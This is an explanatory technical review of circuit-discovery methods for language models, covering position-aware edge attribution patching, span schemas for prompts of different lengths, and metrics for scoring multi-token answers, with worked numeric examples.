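Filler words let researchers keep all the data. Fillers at the start of the prompt leave earlier names misaligned, as left padding does. A filler directly before the shorter name, as in "young Mary", keeps the rest of the sentence aligned with a version that has a two-token name. But it also describes Mary as young, which may affect the model's behavior, whereas left padding doesn't change the wording.

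Some methods don't need pairs of prompts. For example, IBCircuit learns which components to keep by running the model on only the original prompts, so Seth and colleagues could use it with all 334 requests. It is an option when no natural altered prompt has the right length.

### Aligning a few named roles

Wang and colleagues used five token roles in their IOI study: IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and END. The experimenter finds these tokens in each prompt and compares only those positions, so the rest of the sentence can vary in length. This works well when someone already knows which tokens matter. Haklay and colleagues call this approach partial alignment, as opposed to full alignment, where the whole dataset is built from one template with words of fixed length.

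Each of the five roles is a single token, so a two-token name needs a further rule. The experimenter could use its last token, but would miss any head that reads the first one. The choice of roles also depends on human judgement, so the analysis leaves out any important token that nobody thought of. Haklay and colleagues add that manual studies tend to infer connections between heads from attention patterns, although strong attention doesn't prove that a connection affects the answer.

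### Ignoring position

Automatic methods usually score edges, the connections between components. To handle prompts of different lengths, they commonly add up each edge's scores over all positions and then keep or remove the edge at every position.

This can be enough when researchers only want to know which components a model uses for a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits contained different edges, but they largely worked on each other's data. The researchers found no reliable evidence of different computations for common and rare tokens. But they defined their circuits without positions and say they did not test for specialization by position.

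*Circuit-Diff* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts that express the same fact in different words. It adds up the scores of each feature, a pattern in the model's internal values, over all positions in a prompt, then discards features that move in opposite directions in different prompts. This prevents cancellation between prompts, but a feature that pushes in opposite directions at two positions of one prompt can still look unimportant or seem to have a consistent direction.

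### How adding over positions misleads

Haklay and colleagues illustrate two problems with made-up scores for three edges at two positions. The names A, B and C are added here:

| Edge | First example, positions 1 and 2 | Sum | Second example, positions 1 and 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 and −100 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 4 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 |
| C | −10 and 12 | 2 | 1 and 1.5 | 2.5 |

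Edge A has the largest effect at a single position in both examples, but it ranks last when each edge's effects are added across positions. In the first example, its effects have opposite signs and cancel. In the second, the other edges have smaller effects at both positions, which add up to more than edge A's total.

To see how much this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI by several rules. One rule summed the absolute values of all scores, so that nothing could cancel. Another summed the signed scores over the positions of each prompt before taking absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between these two rankings, but by only 3.9% when they applied the same rule to different subsets of the data, so most of the change came from cancellation rather than from the choice of prompts.

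For the second problem, overestimation, they compared the ranking by sum of absolute values with one that used only the largest absolute value at any position in each prompt. The two rankings differed in 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.6% for the control. Among the top 10% of edges, the differences were smaller (12.1% for cancellation and 12.4% for overestimation) but still about five times those for the controls.

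These comparisons show that the rule affects which edges look important, but they do not show which ranking gives the better circuit. Taking the largest absolute value would avoid both problems in the ranking. But a circuit that ignores position still has to include an edge at every position, even if it matters at only one.

### Estimating the effect of an edge

Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which gives each edge a separate score at each position. It builds on edge attribution patching, a fast way to estimate what would happen if the experimenter patched a single edge. For an edge from component u to component v at the same position, the score is

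score(u → v) = (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt, and z*ᵤ is its output on the altered prompt. M is the measure of success, usually the logit difference. ∇ᵥM is the gradient of M with respect to the input of v, and it shows how much M would change if that input changed slightly in any direction.

Suppose u's output has only two values, the altered prompt changes them by 2 and −1, and the gradient is −0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The score is 2 × (−0.3) + (−1) × 0.1 = −0.7, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.7.

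The experimenter can get the scores of all such edges from one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Patching every edge directly would take a separate run for each. However, the estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, so it may be inaccurate for large changes.

### Edges between positions

The formula covers only edges within one position, but IOI depends on attention heads that move information between positions.

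PEAP therefore adds three edges for every head between the position t where it produces its output and each position t′ that it can attend to:

- The value edge replaces the value at t′, which changes what the head copies from there.
- The key edge replaces the key at t′, which changes how much attention that position receives.
- The query edge replaces the query at t, but only where the head compares it with the key at t′.

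For each edge, PEAP recomputes the head's output with that one replacement. The score is the change in the output multiplied by the gradient at the output:

score = (z*ₕ,ₜ − zₕ,ₜ) · ∇M

The subscripts stand for head h at position t, and the gradient is with respect to that head's output. In the Mary and John sentence, the score of the value edge from " Mary" to " to" in a name mover head estimates the effect of copying information about Mary. The scores of the key and query edges between the same positions estimate the effect of the information that makes the head attend to " Mary".

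This makes the graph much larger. For IOI prompts in which the recipient comes first, it averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama 3 8B.

PEAP builds the circuit backward from the logits at the last position. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. This keeps every added edge connected to the logits, whereas simply keeping the highest-scoring edges could leave parts of the circuit disconnected from them. After a chosen number of steps, PEAP removes any components that have no path back to the input tokens.

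### Grouping tokens into spans

If all prompts line up, the experimenter can average the score of each edge at each position. Otherwise, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides every prompt into the same ordered list of labelled spans. Each span covers a run of neighbouring tokens, and together the spans cover the whole prompt. Their hand-written schema for IOI with the recipient first has nine:

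| Span | Text in the example |
|---|---|
| Prefix | When |
| IO | Mary |
| and | and |
| S1 | John |
| S1+1 | went |
| First action | to the store, |
| S2 | John |
| Second action | gave a drink |
| END | to |

The two action spans can have any number of tokens, so "to the store" can match a longer place name. The name spans could also hold more than one token. The method then treats each span as if it were a single position. For every edge between two spans, it adds up the scores of all matching token-level edges in a prompt and averages these sums over the dataset:

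span score(e) = (1 / number of prompts) × Σ over prompts Σ over matching edges score(e′)

Here e is an edge between spans and e′ is one of the token-level edges that it covers.

### An example with one-token and two-token givers

Take two IOI prompts. John is the giver in one, and Emilee, split into " Emi" and "lee", is the giver in the other. Consider the value edges from the S2 span to END for two heads, A and B. All the scores in this example are invented:

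| Head | " John" to END | " Emi" to END | "lee" to END | Sum for Emilee | Average of John and Emilee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Head A's edge has the larger absolute average, so the method would add it to the circuit before head B's. To evaluate the circuit, the experimenter converts the span edge back into token edges, keeping one for John, from " John" to " to", and two for Emilee, from " Emi" and "lee" to " to". The experimenter then ablates every edge outside the circuit. Since the same circuit has a different number of edges in different prompts, Haklay and colleagues report the average size.

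A schema doesn't completely prevent cancellation. Head B's edge from " Emi" has a larger effect than either of head A's edges from Emilee's name, but most of that effect cancels out in the sum. Effects can also cancel between prompts, because the method averages signed scores.

To show which sentences influenced others, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores between all pairs of tokens in two sentences instead of adding them. Averaging within a span in the same way would change head A's score for Emilee from −0.6 to −0.3. Averaging stops long spans from getting high scores just because they contain more tokens, but it also dilutes the effect of one important token in a long name.

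A single span for the whole name also hides how the model joins the name's tokens. An edge from " Emi" to "lee" starts and ends in the same span, so the method combines it with edges from each token to itself. To study the joining step, an experimenter could use one span for the first token of a name and another for the rest. Haklay and colleagues allow empty spans, so a one-token name would leave the second span empty. But the formula divides by the total number of prompts, so edges from that span would get low scores if most names had one token. Averaging only over prompts with multi-token names would avoid this.

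A schema lets the experimenter combine different pairs, but the two prompts in each pair must still match in length, because the formula subtracts values at the same position. To replace Emilee in the altered prompt, the experimenter would have to use another two-token name.

### What the experiments found

Haklay and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on greater-than and IOI, and Llama 3 8B on IOI and Winobias, a test of gender bias. For each task, they used 500 prompts to find a circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. They measured soft faithfulness, which is the circuit's score on the task divided by the full model's, and hard faithfulness, which is the share of prompts for which the circuit and the model have the same most likely next token.

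The first experiments used the greater-than task, where all prompts align by position and no schema is needed. Circuits that took position into account were about as faithful as those that ignored it, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction arises because a method that ignores position must include each chosen edge at every position, but the experimenter still has far fewer edges to explain.

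On the other tasks, position-aware circuits also reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes, which is good evidence that position matters in both models. The results are weaker evidence about names split into several tokens, because none of these datasets contained any. The IOI names and the 32 professions in the Winobias dataset are all single tokens, and the prompts in these two tasks differ in length because of their other words. The method can include longer names without changes, but these results don't show how well it would work with them.

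The Winobias experiment also showed why it helps to look at circuits of several sizes. The prompts make clear whether "she" is, for example, the doctor or the nurse, and end with text such as "The pronoun she refers to the". Haklay and colleagues chose cases in which "she" was the person with the stereotypically male job and Llama gave the biased, wrong answer. Small circuits often favored the right answer, while larger ones increasingly reproduced the bias. The effect was stronger in circuits that took position into account. Some components may support both answers, but the researchers didn't examine them individually.

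### Schemas written by a language model

Designing a schema by hand takes time and some knowledge of how the model does the task. Haklay and colleagues therefore asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do it. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Show Claude three groups of five prompts and ask for a schema for each group.
2. Ask it to combine the three into one schema.
3. Have it apply the schema to the 15 prompts, and start again if fewer than 80% of the results are valid.
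4. Have it divide every prompt in the dataset into the chosen spans.

A result is valid if it uses exactly the listed spans, in the right order, and assigns every token to one of them. Code can check this. The researchers discarded invalid results and accepted a run if at least 90% of the dataset was valid.

In another version, they also showed Claude which tokens seemed to affect how well the model under study did the task. They scored each token's importance by combining its input vector with the gradient of the task's measure of success. After applying a softmax to the scores, they marked the tokens with an above-average share of the total, and told Claude to give a token its own span if it was important in many prompts.

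Giving Claude the importance marks usually helped. In greater-than, the human schema separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, which the model has to compare with its answer. Claude also separated them when it had the marks, but otherwise put all four digits in one span. The single-span version gave less faithful circuits at small sizes but more faithful ones at larger sizes.

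With the importance marks, Claude's schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas. For Llama on IOI, the circuits from Claude's schemas were slightly more faithful, but the detailed results show no clear difference between the two. Nothing suggested that the human schema, designed around GPT-2 small, was the best one for Llama.

In the runs used for the main results, 92% to 100% of Claude's divisions were valid. They matched a person's division for 82% to 100% of the spans, depending on the task. But these runs were the best of three for each task and method, and in one of the others only 48% of the divisions were valid. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B didn't meet the researchers' standards, though newer models may do better.

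For a dataset built from templates, the experimenter may not need a language model to apply the schema, because the code that inserts the names can also record where each one begins and ends. A language model is more useful for natural sentences, where the spans have no fixed markers.

### Later use of the method

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used PEAP to study how five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters rate text, for example by scoring the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. Such judgements require the model to compare separate parts of a prompt, so edges between positions are important.

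They also improved how the method combines pairs. In half of their pairs, the original prompt deserved the higher rating, and in the other half the altered prompt did. Adding the scores directly would cancel effects that have the same meaning but opposite signs, so they corrected for the direction of each pair. Restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference between the two ratings in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, while restoring randomly chosen edges recovered almost none.

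Feldhus and colleagues then repeated the analysis for two models using LRPEAP, which has a different rule for computing the backward pass. They found the same shared components in the middle and later layers, so the main result doesn't depend on one way of estimating the scores.

Their study shows that PEAP can work in larger models and with more varied text. But they still matched the number of tokens within each pair, and they ignored positions when comparing the circuits for different tasks. Ignoring positions made it simple to compare tasks with different wording, but it discarded information about where the shared edges operate.

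Seth and colleagues include PEAP in CircuitKIT, which makes it easier to try, but they list it as a research method that they have checked only on GPT-2 and IOI. Anyone who uses it on another model should therefore confirm some of the highest-scoring edges by patching them directly.

### Limits of schemas

The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If Mary comes before John in one sentence and after him in another, an edge from her name to his exists only in the first. One schema could cover both orders by putting the two names in a single span, but that would combine names the model has to tell apart. Haklay and colleagues therefore split IOI by name order.

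There is also no agreed way to choose the best schema in advance. Longer spans allow more varied prompts but hide differences between the tokens within them. A reasonable test is to find circuits of the same size using several schemas and compare their faithfulness on held-out prompts.

The measure of success, such as the logit difference in IOI, still comes from one position at the end of the prompt. Feldhus and colleagues average the possible ratings, weighted by probability, but each rating is also a single token. Sun extended a related method to answers of several tokens, but did not give each position its own edges. With the current PEAP, it is therefore easier to include Emilee as the giver than as the recipient, because the model has to write the recipient's name.

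## Scoring answers of several tokens

If Emilee receives the drink, the model has to produce two tokens, " Emi" and then "lee". The logit difference compares two tokens at one position, so it can't score the whole name. Many answers in factual recall, such as the names of authors and company founders, also span several tokens. Several metrics can score such answers, but they measure different things and can rank the same answers differently.

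### Five metrics

In these formulas, p is the prompt and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the right answer. P is a probability from the intact model, and P′ is the same probability after an intervention such as an ablation. The logarithms are natural.

| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First token | log P(t₁ given p) | Does the model start the answer? |
| Whole answer | log P(t₁ given p) + log P(t₂ given p, t₁) + ... | How likely is the model to write all of it? |
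| Average per token | Whole-answer score ÷ n | How predictable is a typical token of the answer? |
| Difference between answers | log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer) | Which of two answers is likelier, and by how much? |
| Divergence | Σ P(v) log [P(v) ÷ P′(v)], over all tokens v | How much does the intervention change the predictions? |

To compute the whole-answer score, the experimenter adds the right answer to the prompt and runs the model once on the combined text. The model's output at the position just before each answer token gives that token's probability. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model receives the correct earlier tokens even where it would have written something else. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this summed score to calculate how much each prompt token contributes to a whole output.

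The sum does not depend on whether the answer ends after its last scored token, so the probability of "New York", for example, includes the probability of "New York City". To exclude longer answers, the experimenter can also score the token that should come next, such as a full stop.

### First tokens and full answers can disagree

Suppose the right and wrong answers have two tokens each, with these probabilities:

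| Answer | First token | Second token, given the first | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Scoring only the first token ranks the wrong answer higher, even though the full right answer is 3.6 times as likely as the full wrong one. The wrong answer's first token is likely because it also begins other continuations, as " New" does. It has a probability of 0.5, while the full wrong answer has a probability of only 0.1.

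The difference between the full answers is a sum of two parts:

log(0.4 ÷ 0.5) + log(0.9 ÷ 0.2) = −0.22 + 1.50 = 1.28

If two answers begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel. The comparison between New York and New Delhi then depends only on " York" and " Delhi", so this metric can still distinguish them, whereas a first-token logit difference would always be zero.

None of these numbers measures what the model would write. If it always chose the most likely next token, it would start with the wrong answer's first token and could never produce the right answer. If it sampled from its probabilities, it would write the right answer 36% of the time. To report accuracy, an experimenter should therefore let the model generate text and check the result. Sun did this in the addition study, counting only exact matches.

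### What dividing by length does

Each extra token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number no greater than 1, so longer answers tend to score lower. A common correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this can favor longer answers instead.

Scoring answers by their average log-probability per token can favour a longer answer that the model is less likely to write. For example, a one-token answer might have a probability of 0.30, while the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.20, 0.95 and 0.95. The longer answer has a total probability of only 0.18, but its average log-probability corresponds to 0.57 per token because its last two tokens are easy to predict after the first.

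Averaging a score over an answer's tokens is a particular problem for names that the tokenizer splits. If it splits a name into more pieces and the later ones are nearly certain, the average rises even though the model is no better at identifying the answer.

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens is more useful for averaging patching results across prompts, because it stops long answers from dominating the average. It also shrinks effects on the first token. If an ablation halves the probability of the first token and changes nothing else, the log-probability of the answer falls by 0.69. After division, the fall is 0.35 for a two-token answer and 0.14 for a five-token one.

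### Later tokens may measure word completion

Scoring the full answer corrects the error in the first example, but teacher forcing can cause a different one. Once the model has received the first token of a name, it may be able to predict the rest without having learned the fact. A model that gives the first token of the right author's name a probability of 0.001 may still give the second token 0.9, because the name appeared in its training data.

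Suppose an experimenter ablates two components, one at a time, and measures the right answer from the earlier example:

| Component ablated | First token | Second token | Change in log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.69 |

Components A and B have the same total effect, but A helps the model choose the answer, while B helps it finish a word it has already started. A circuit built from the totals would include both as parts of factual recall. Longer names have more completion steps, so components like B could dominate the circuit.

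The remedy is to report the effect on each token as well as the total. This takes no extra work, since the experimenter already computes every token's probability to get the total.

In IOI with Emilee as the recipient, "lee" is usually easy to copy from the prompt. If P("lee") stays close to 1 throughout, the whole-answer score and the first-token score will be almost the same, and the first-token score is enough. But when both names start with " Emi", the model chooses between them at the second token. The token that matters is the first one where the two answers differ, so an experimenter can't decide in advance that the first token measures recall and the later ones measure spelling.

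Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a tutorial for a library that traces which inputs affect generated text, compares masculine and feminine Italian translations of "I said hi to the manager". The model strongly prefers the masculine article "il" to the feminine "la", but the choice makes almost no difference to the tokens that follow. Averaging over the whole sentence would therefore dilute the effect at the article.

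In longer texts, the sources of information also change from token to token. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) calculated attribution scores for each token a model generated. The original prompt had the most influence on the early and middle tokens, while the influence of the model's own earlier output grew steadily. Attribution patterns were similar for nearby tokens and substantially different for distant ones. But the choice of tokens doesn't always change the conclusion. In a subset of results from Qwen3-4B, one trend had the same direction whether the analysis used the full output, the first token, the last token or the first five.

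### Divergence ignores which answer is right

Divergence compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. The formula in the table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change and positive otherwise.

KL divergence doesn't take into account which answer is right, so it can't show whether an ablation helps or harms the model. Suppose the model gives the right first token a probability of 0.4, the wrong one 0.5 and all other tokens a total of 0.1. One ablation swaps the first two probabilities, which makes the right token the most likely. Another lowers the right token to 0.3 and raises the wrong one to 0.6. The divergences are 0.022 and 0.024, so the two ablated components look almost equally important. Subtracting the wrong token's probability from the right one's would show that the ablations have opposite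 effects.

Divergence is useful when there is no single right answer, or when the experimenter wants a circuit that reproduces the model's errors as well as its successes. It is a poor choice for finding what makes the model prefer Emilee to John, because it also gives a score to components that affect only the probability of " the".

Divergence also needs care with fast methods that estimate the effect of a patch from a gradient. Divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, so its gradient there is zero, and a method that used only that gradient would give every connection a score of zero. Sun avoided this by using a variant of edge attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the original value and the patched one.

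### Sun's next-token and joint-token metrics

Sun developed two ways to apply divergence to answers of several tokens. For an answer of two tokens, write D₁ for the divergence between the intact and altered models at the first token. Write D₂(t) for their divergence at the second token when the first token is t. The next-token metric is

next-token = D₁ + D₂(t₁)

where t₁ is the expected first token. The experimenter supplies t₁, as in teacher forcing, and checks how much the intervention changes each prediction.

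The joint-token metric treats the two tokens as one outcome. It is the divergence between the models' probabilities for all possible pairs of tokens. For any pair (t, u), the probability is P(t) × P(u given t), so the logarithm of the ratio between the models splits in two:

log [P(t, u) ÷ P′(t, u)] = log [P(t) ÷ P′(t)] + log [P(u given t) ÷ P′(u given t)]

Divergence is the average of this quantity over the pairs that the intact model would write. The first part doesn't depend on u, so its average is D₁. For a fixed t, the average of the second part is D₂(t), and t occurs with probability P(t). This gives

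joint-token = D₁ + Σ P(t) × D₂(t), over all first tokens t

The two metrics differ only in the last term. The next-token metric uses the expected first token, while the joint-token metric averages over all the first tokens the model might write.

The model in the earlier example gives the right first token a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.5. Suppose an ablation leaves these probabilities unchanged but changes those for the second token. The divergence at the second token is 0.3 after the right first token, 0.1 after the wrong one and 0 after any other. The next-token metric is 0.3, and the joint-token metric is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.17. If the ablation affected only what comes after the wrong first token, the next-token metric would be zero, although the model produces that token half the time.

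The metrics give the same value when the model is certain of the expected first token, because the average then has only one term. They also agree when the intervention's effect on the second prediction doesn't depend on the first token, which includes having no effect. The next-token metric takes less compute and should therefore be a good substitute on tasks the model does almost perfectly. The two can differ a lot for facts the model is unsure about.

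The joint-token metric takes a lot of computation because it averages over every possible beginning of an answer. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible first tokens, and an exact calculation needs both models' second-token predictions after each one. Three-token answers have about 2.5 billion possible two-token beginnings. An experimenter could sample beginnings from the intact model instead, but the estimate would be noisier. The next-token metric needs only one run of each model on the prompt and the expected answer, however long the answer is.

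The next-token metric leaves out the last token of the expected answer, because it uses the answer only to set up the next prediction. For the same prompt, "New York" and "New Delhi" would get identical scores. To distinguish between them, an experimenter can replace the KL divergence at each step with the log-probability of the correct token. Sun notes that other metrics can replace KL divergence.

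Sun used the next-token version for the addition experiments and described both metrics as one attempt to extend existing methods. Sun developed them because almost all the mechanistic interpretability work Sun knew of in 2025 dealt with tasks with single-token outputs.

### Replacing the answer with a letter

Researchers can avoid these metrics by turning the task into a multiple-choice question. A prompt asking who wrote *Middlemarch* can list "A. George Eliot" and "B. Thomas Hardy" and end with "Answer:". The names can have any number of tokens, since the model only has to write a letter. The ordinary logit difference then works, provided the experimenter handles the space before the letter correctly.

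In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions to study circuits in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Sun lists their work among studies of how circuits change as models grow.

Answering with a letter changes the task, however. The prompt already contains the right author, so the model has to recognize the name rather than recall it. The model then has to connect the name to its letter, which the original question doesn't require, and it never writes the name. If an experimenter wants to study how GPT-2 copies the name Emilee, asking whether A or B received the drink removes the copying from the task.

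The workaround is also no use for GPT-2 small, which does little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

In a model that can do the task, the components that patching reveals depend on the altered prompt. If the altered prompt swaps the two authors, the right letter changes from A to B but the right author stays the same, so patching finds the components that track the letters. If the altered prompt instead asks about *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the right author changes as well, so the result can also include components that connect books with authors. The two titles must take up the same number of tokens, so an experimenter may need to add padding or choose other books. Swapping authors whose names differ in length causes a less obvious misalignment, because the prompt keeps its total length but the letter B moves.

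The experimenter should also put the right answer under each letter equally often. Otherwise, a component that simply promotes "A" could look as if it supports the right answer.

Questions of this kind are now standard in circuit research. MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, is one of the 16 tasks built into CircuitKIT. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) searched for a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one circuit for a whole task. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question. A circuit found for one question may not work on another.

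### How current tools choose a target

Attribution graphs are a newer way to trace a model's answer. The researcher first replaces the outputs of the MLPs with sums of features, which are patterns that people can often interpret. The graph then shows how the prompt's tokens and the active features contribute to other features and to the model's output. The researcher still has to choose which output to trace back from.

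In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe a software library for making these graphs. It works for any behaviour that a researcher can express as a single next-token prediction. By default, it takes the most likely next tokens as the graph's targets, adding them in order until it has ten or they cover 95% of the probability. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.06, the graph has three targets. When the probability is spread over more tokens, the graph has more targets, up to ten.

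With this default, the researcher doesn't have to choose a wrong answer for comparison. But when answers have several tokens, the targets are only the first tokens of possible continuations. A graph for Emilee would show what promotes " Emi" but not what promotes "lee". To trace the second token, the researcher has to add " Emi" to the prompt and make another graph.

The command-line example in the circuit-tracer library's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* takes the same approach. Its prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IAS", which leaves the model only the last letter of the acronym to supply. The graph can't show how the model would have produced the first three letters.

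Hanna and colleagues also allow targets that combine logits, such as the difference between the logits of two names. This difference is usually the better target for IOI. A feature that makes the model more likely to write a name in general raises the logits of both " Mary" and " John", so it can have a strong connection to each token separately but has little effect on the difference between them.

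*ADAG* (2026), a method that uses a language model to describe the parts of a graph, starts from the five highest logits by default. Its experiments include questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. Here too, a capital whose name is several tokens long would be represented only by its first token, unless the researcher changed the prompt or the target.

CircuitKIT, by Seth and colleagues, uses the logit difference as its default metric. Before searching for a circuit, it runs eight basic checks on a new dataset, including whether a single token determines the answer. Researchers can add metrics for longer outputs by writing a small module that supplies the data and the scoring function. An early module for another benchmark took about 50 lines of code, so the work is manageable, though deciding what to measure is harder.

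Tools that read a model's internal state can have a similar limitation. The Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, estimates which tokens an internal state makes the model more likely to write later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a tokenizer may split. If the lens shows only "photo", the researcher can't tell whether the model represents photoperiodism or another word that starts the same way.

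### Circuits for longer outputs

Barez and colleagues note in their 2026 review that most circuit-discovery methods still explain how a model produces one specific token. Finding and summarizing the computations behind many generated tokens remains difficult because those computations interact across the output. Sun's 2025 remark is therefore still largely true of circuits, although researchers have begun to work on longer outputs in several ways.

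One approach follows influence through the text the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* treats every generated token as a separate prediction and gives each one a row of scores for the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt token has a direct score of 0.1 for the final answer and a score of 0.8 for an intermediate token, which has a score of 0.5 for the answer. The indirect route contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the direct score would leave out most of the influence.

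*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, describes a related method called FlashTrace. FlashTrace combines scores over a span of output tokens and then follows the influence that passed through earlier generated tokens, for a limited number of steps. This makes it convenient for scoring a name of several tokens, since the target can be the whole name.

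These methods identify which parts of the text influenced the output, but they don't provide a circuit. Barez and colleagues make this distinction for input attribution in general, which doesn't show how the model processed its inputs. For example, a high score for " Emi" in the prompt wouldn't show whether a name mover head or an induction head copied it.

Another option is to make circuit graphs for only some of the tokens. For models that write out their reasoning, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in each sentence and combines the results into a graph for the sentence. This takes less computation than making a graph for every token, but the result depends on which tokens are selected. If they are easy completions, the graph may show how the model finishes words instead of how it reasons.

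Sun tried a form of patching for outputs that have no fixed right answer. After letting the model write a response, Sun ran it on the same text with the response replaced by the same number of padding tokens, and saved the internal values. Sun then ran the model on the full text and patched in the saved values. A component counted as important if patching it made the model less able to reproduce its response.

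Sun used this method with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on statements about sport, such as whether a given player could have scored a touchdown. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Sun divided the questions into five random groups, ranked the connections by importance within each group, and compared the rankings. The rankings agreed more closely when the models wrote out their reasoning, and accuracy was also higher.

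Sun suggests that written reasoning may help by breaking a problem into steps that reuse the same components. The experiment doesn't rule out that the rankings are steadier simply because a long response has many more tokens to average over than a short answer. Much of the response is also ordinary wording that any of the questions might produce. Scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately would help distinguish these explanations.

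All these methods assume that the model writes from left to right. Barez and colleagues point out that diffusion-based language models instead fill in tokens at several positions at once, over repeated rounds. Such a model could write "lee" before " Emi", or both together, so an experimenter couldn't simply score the second token given the first.
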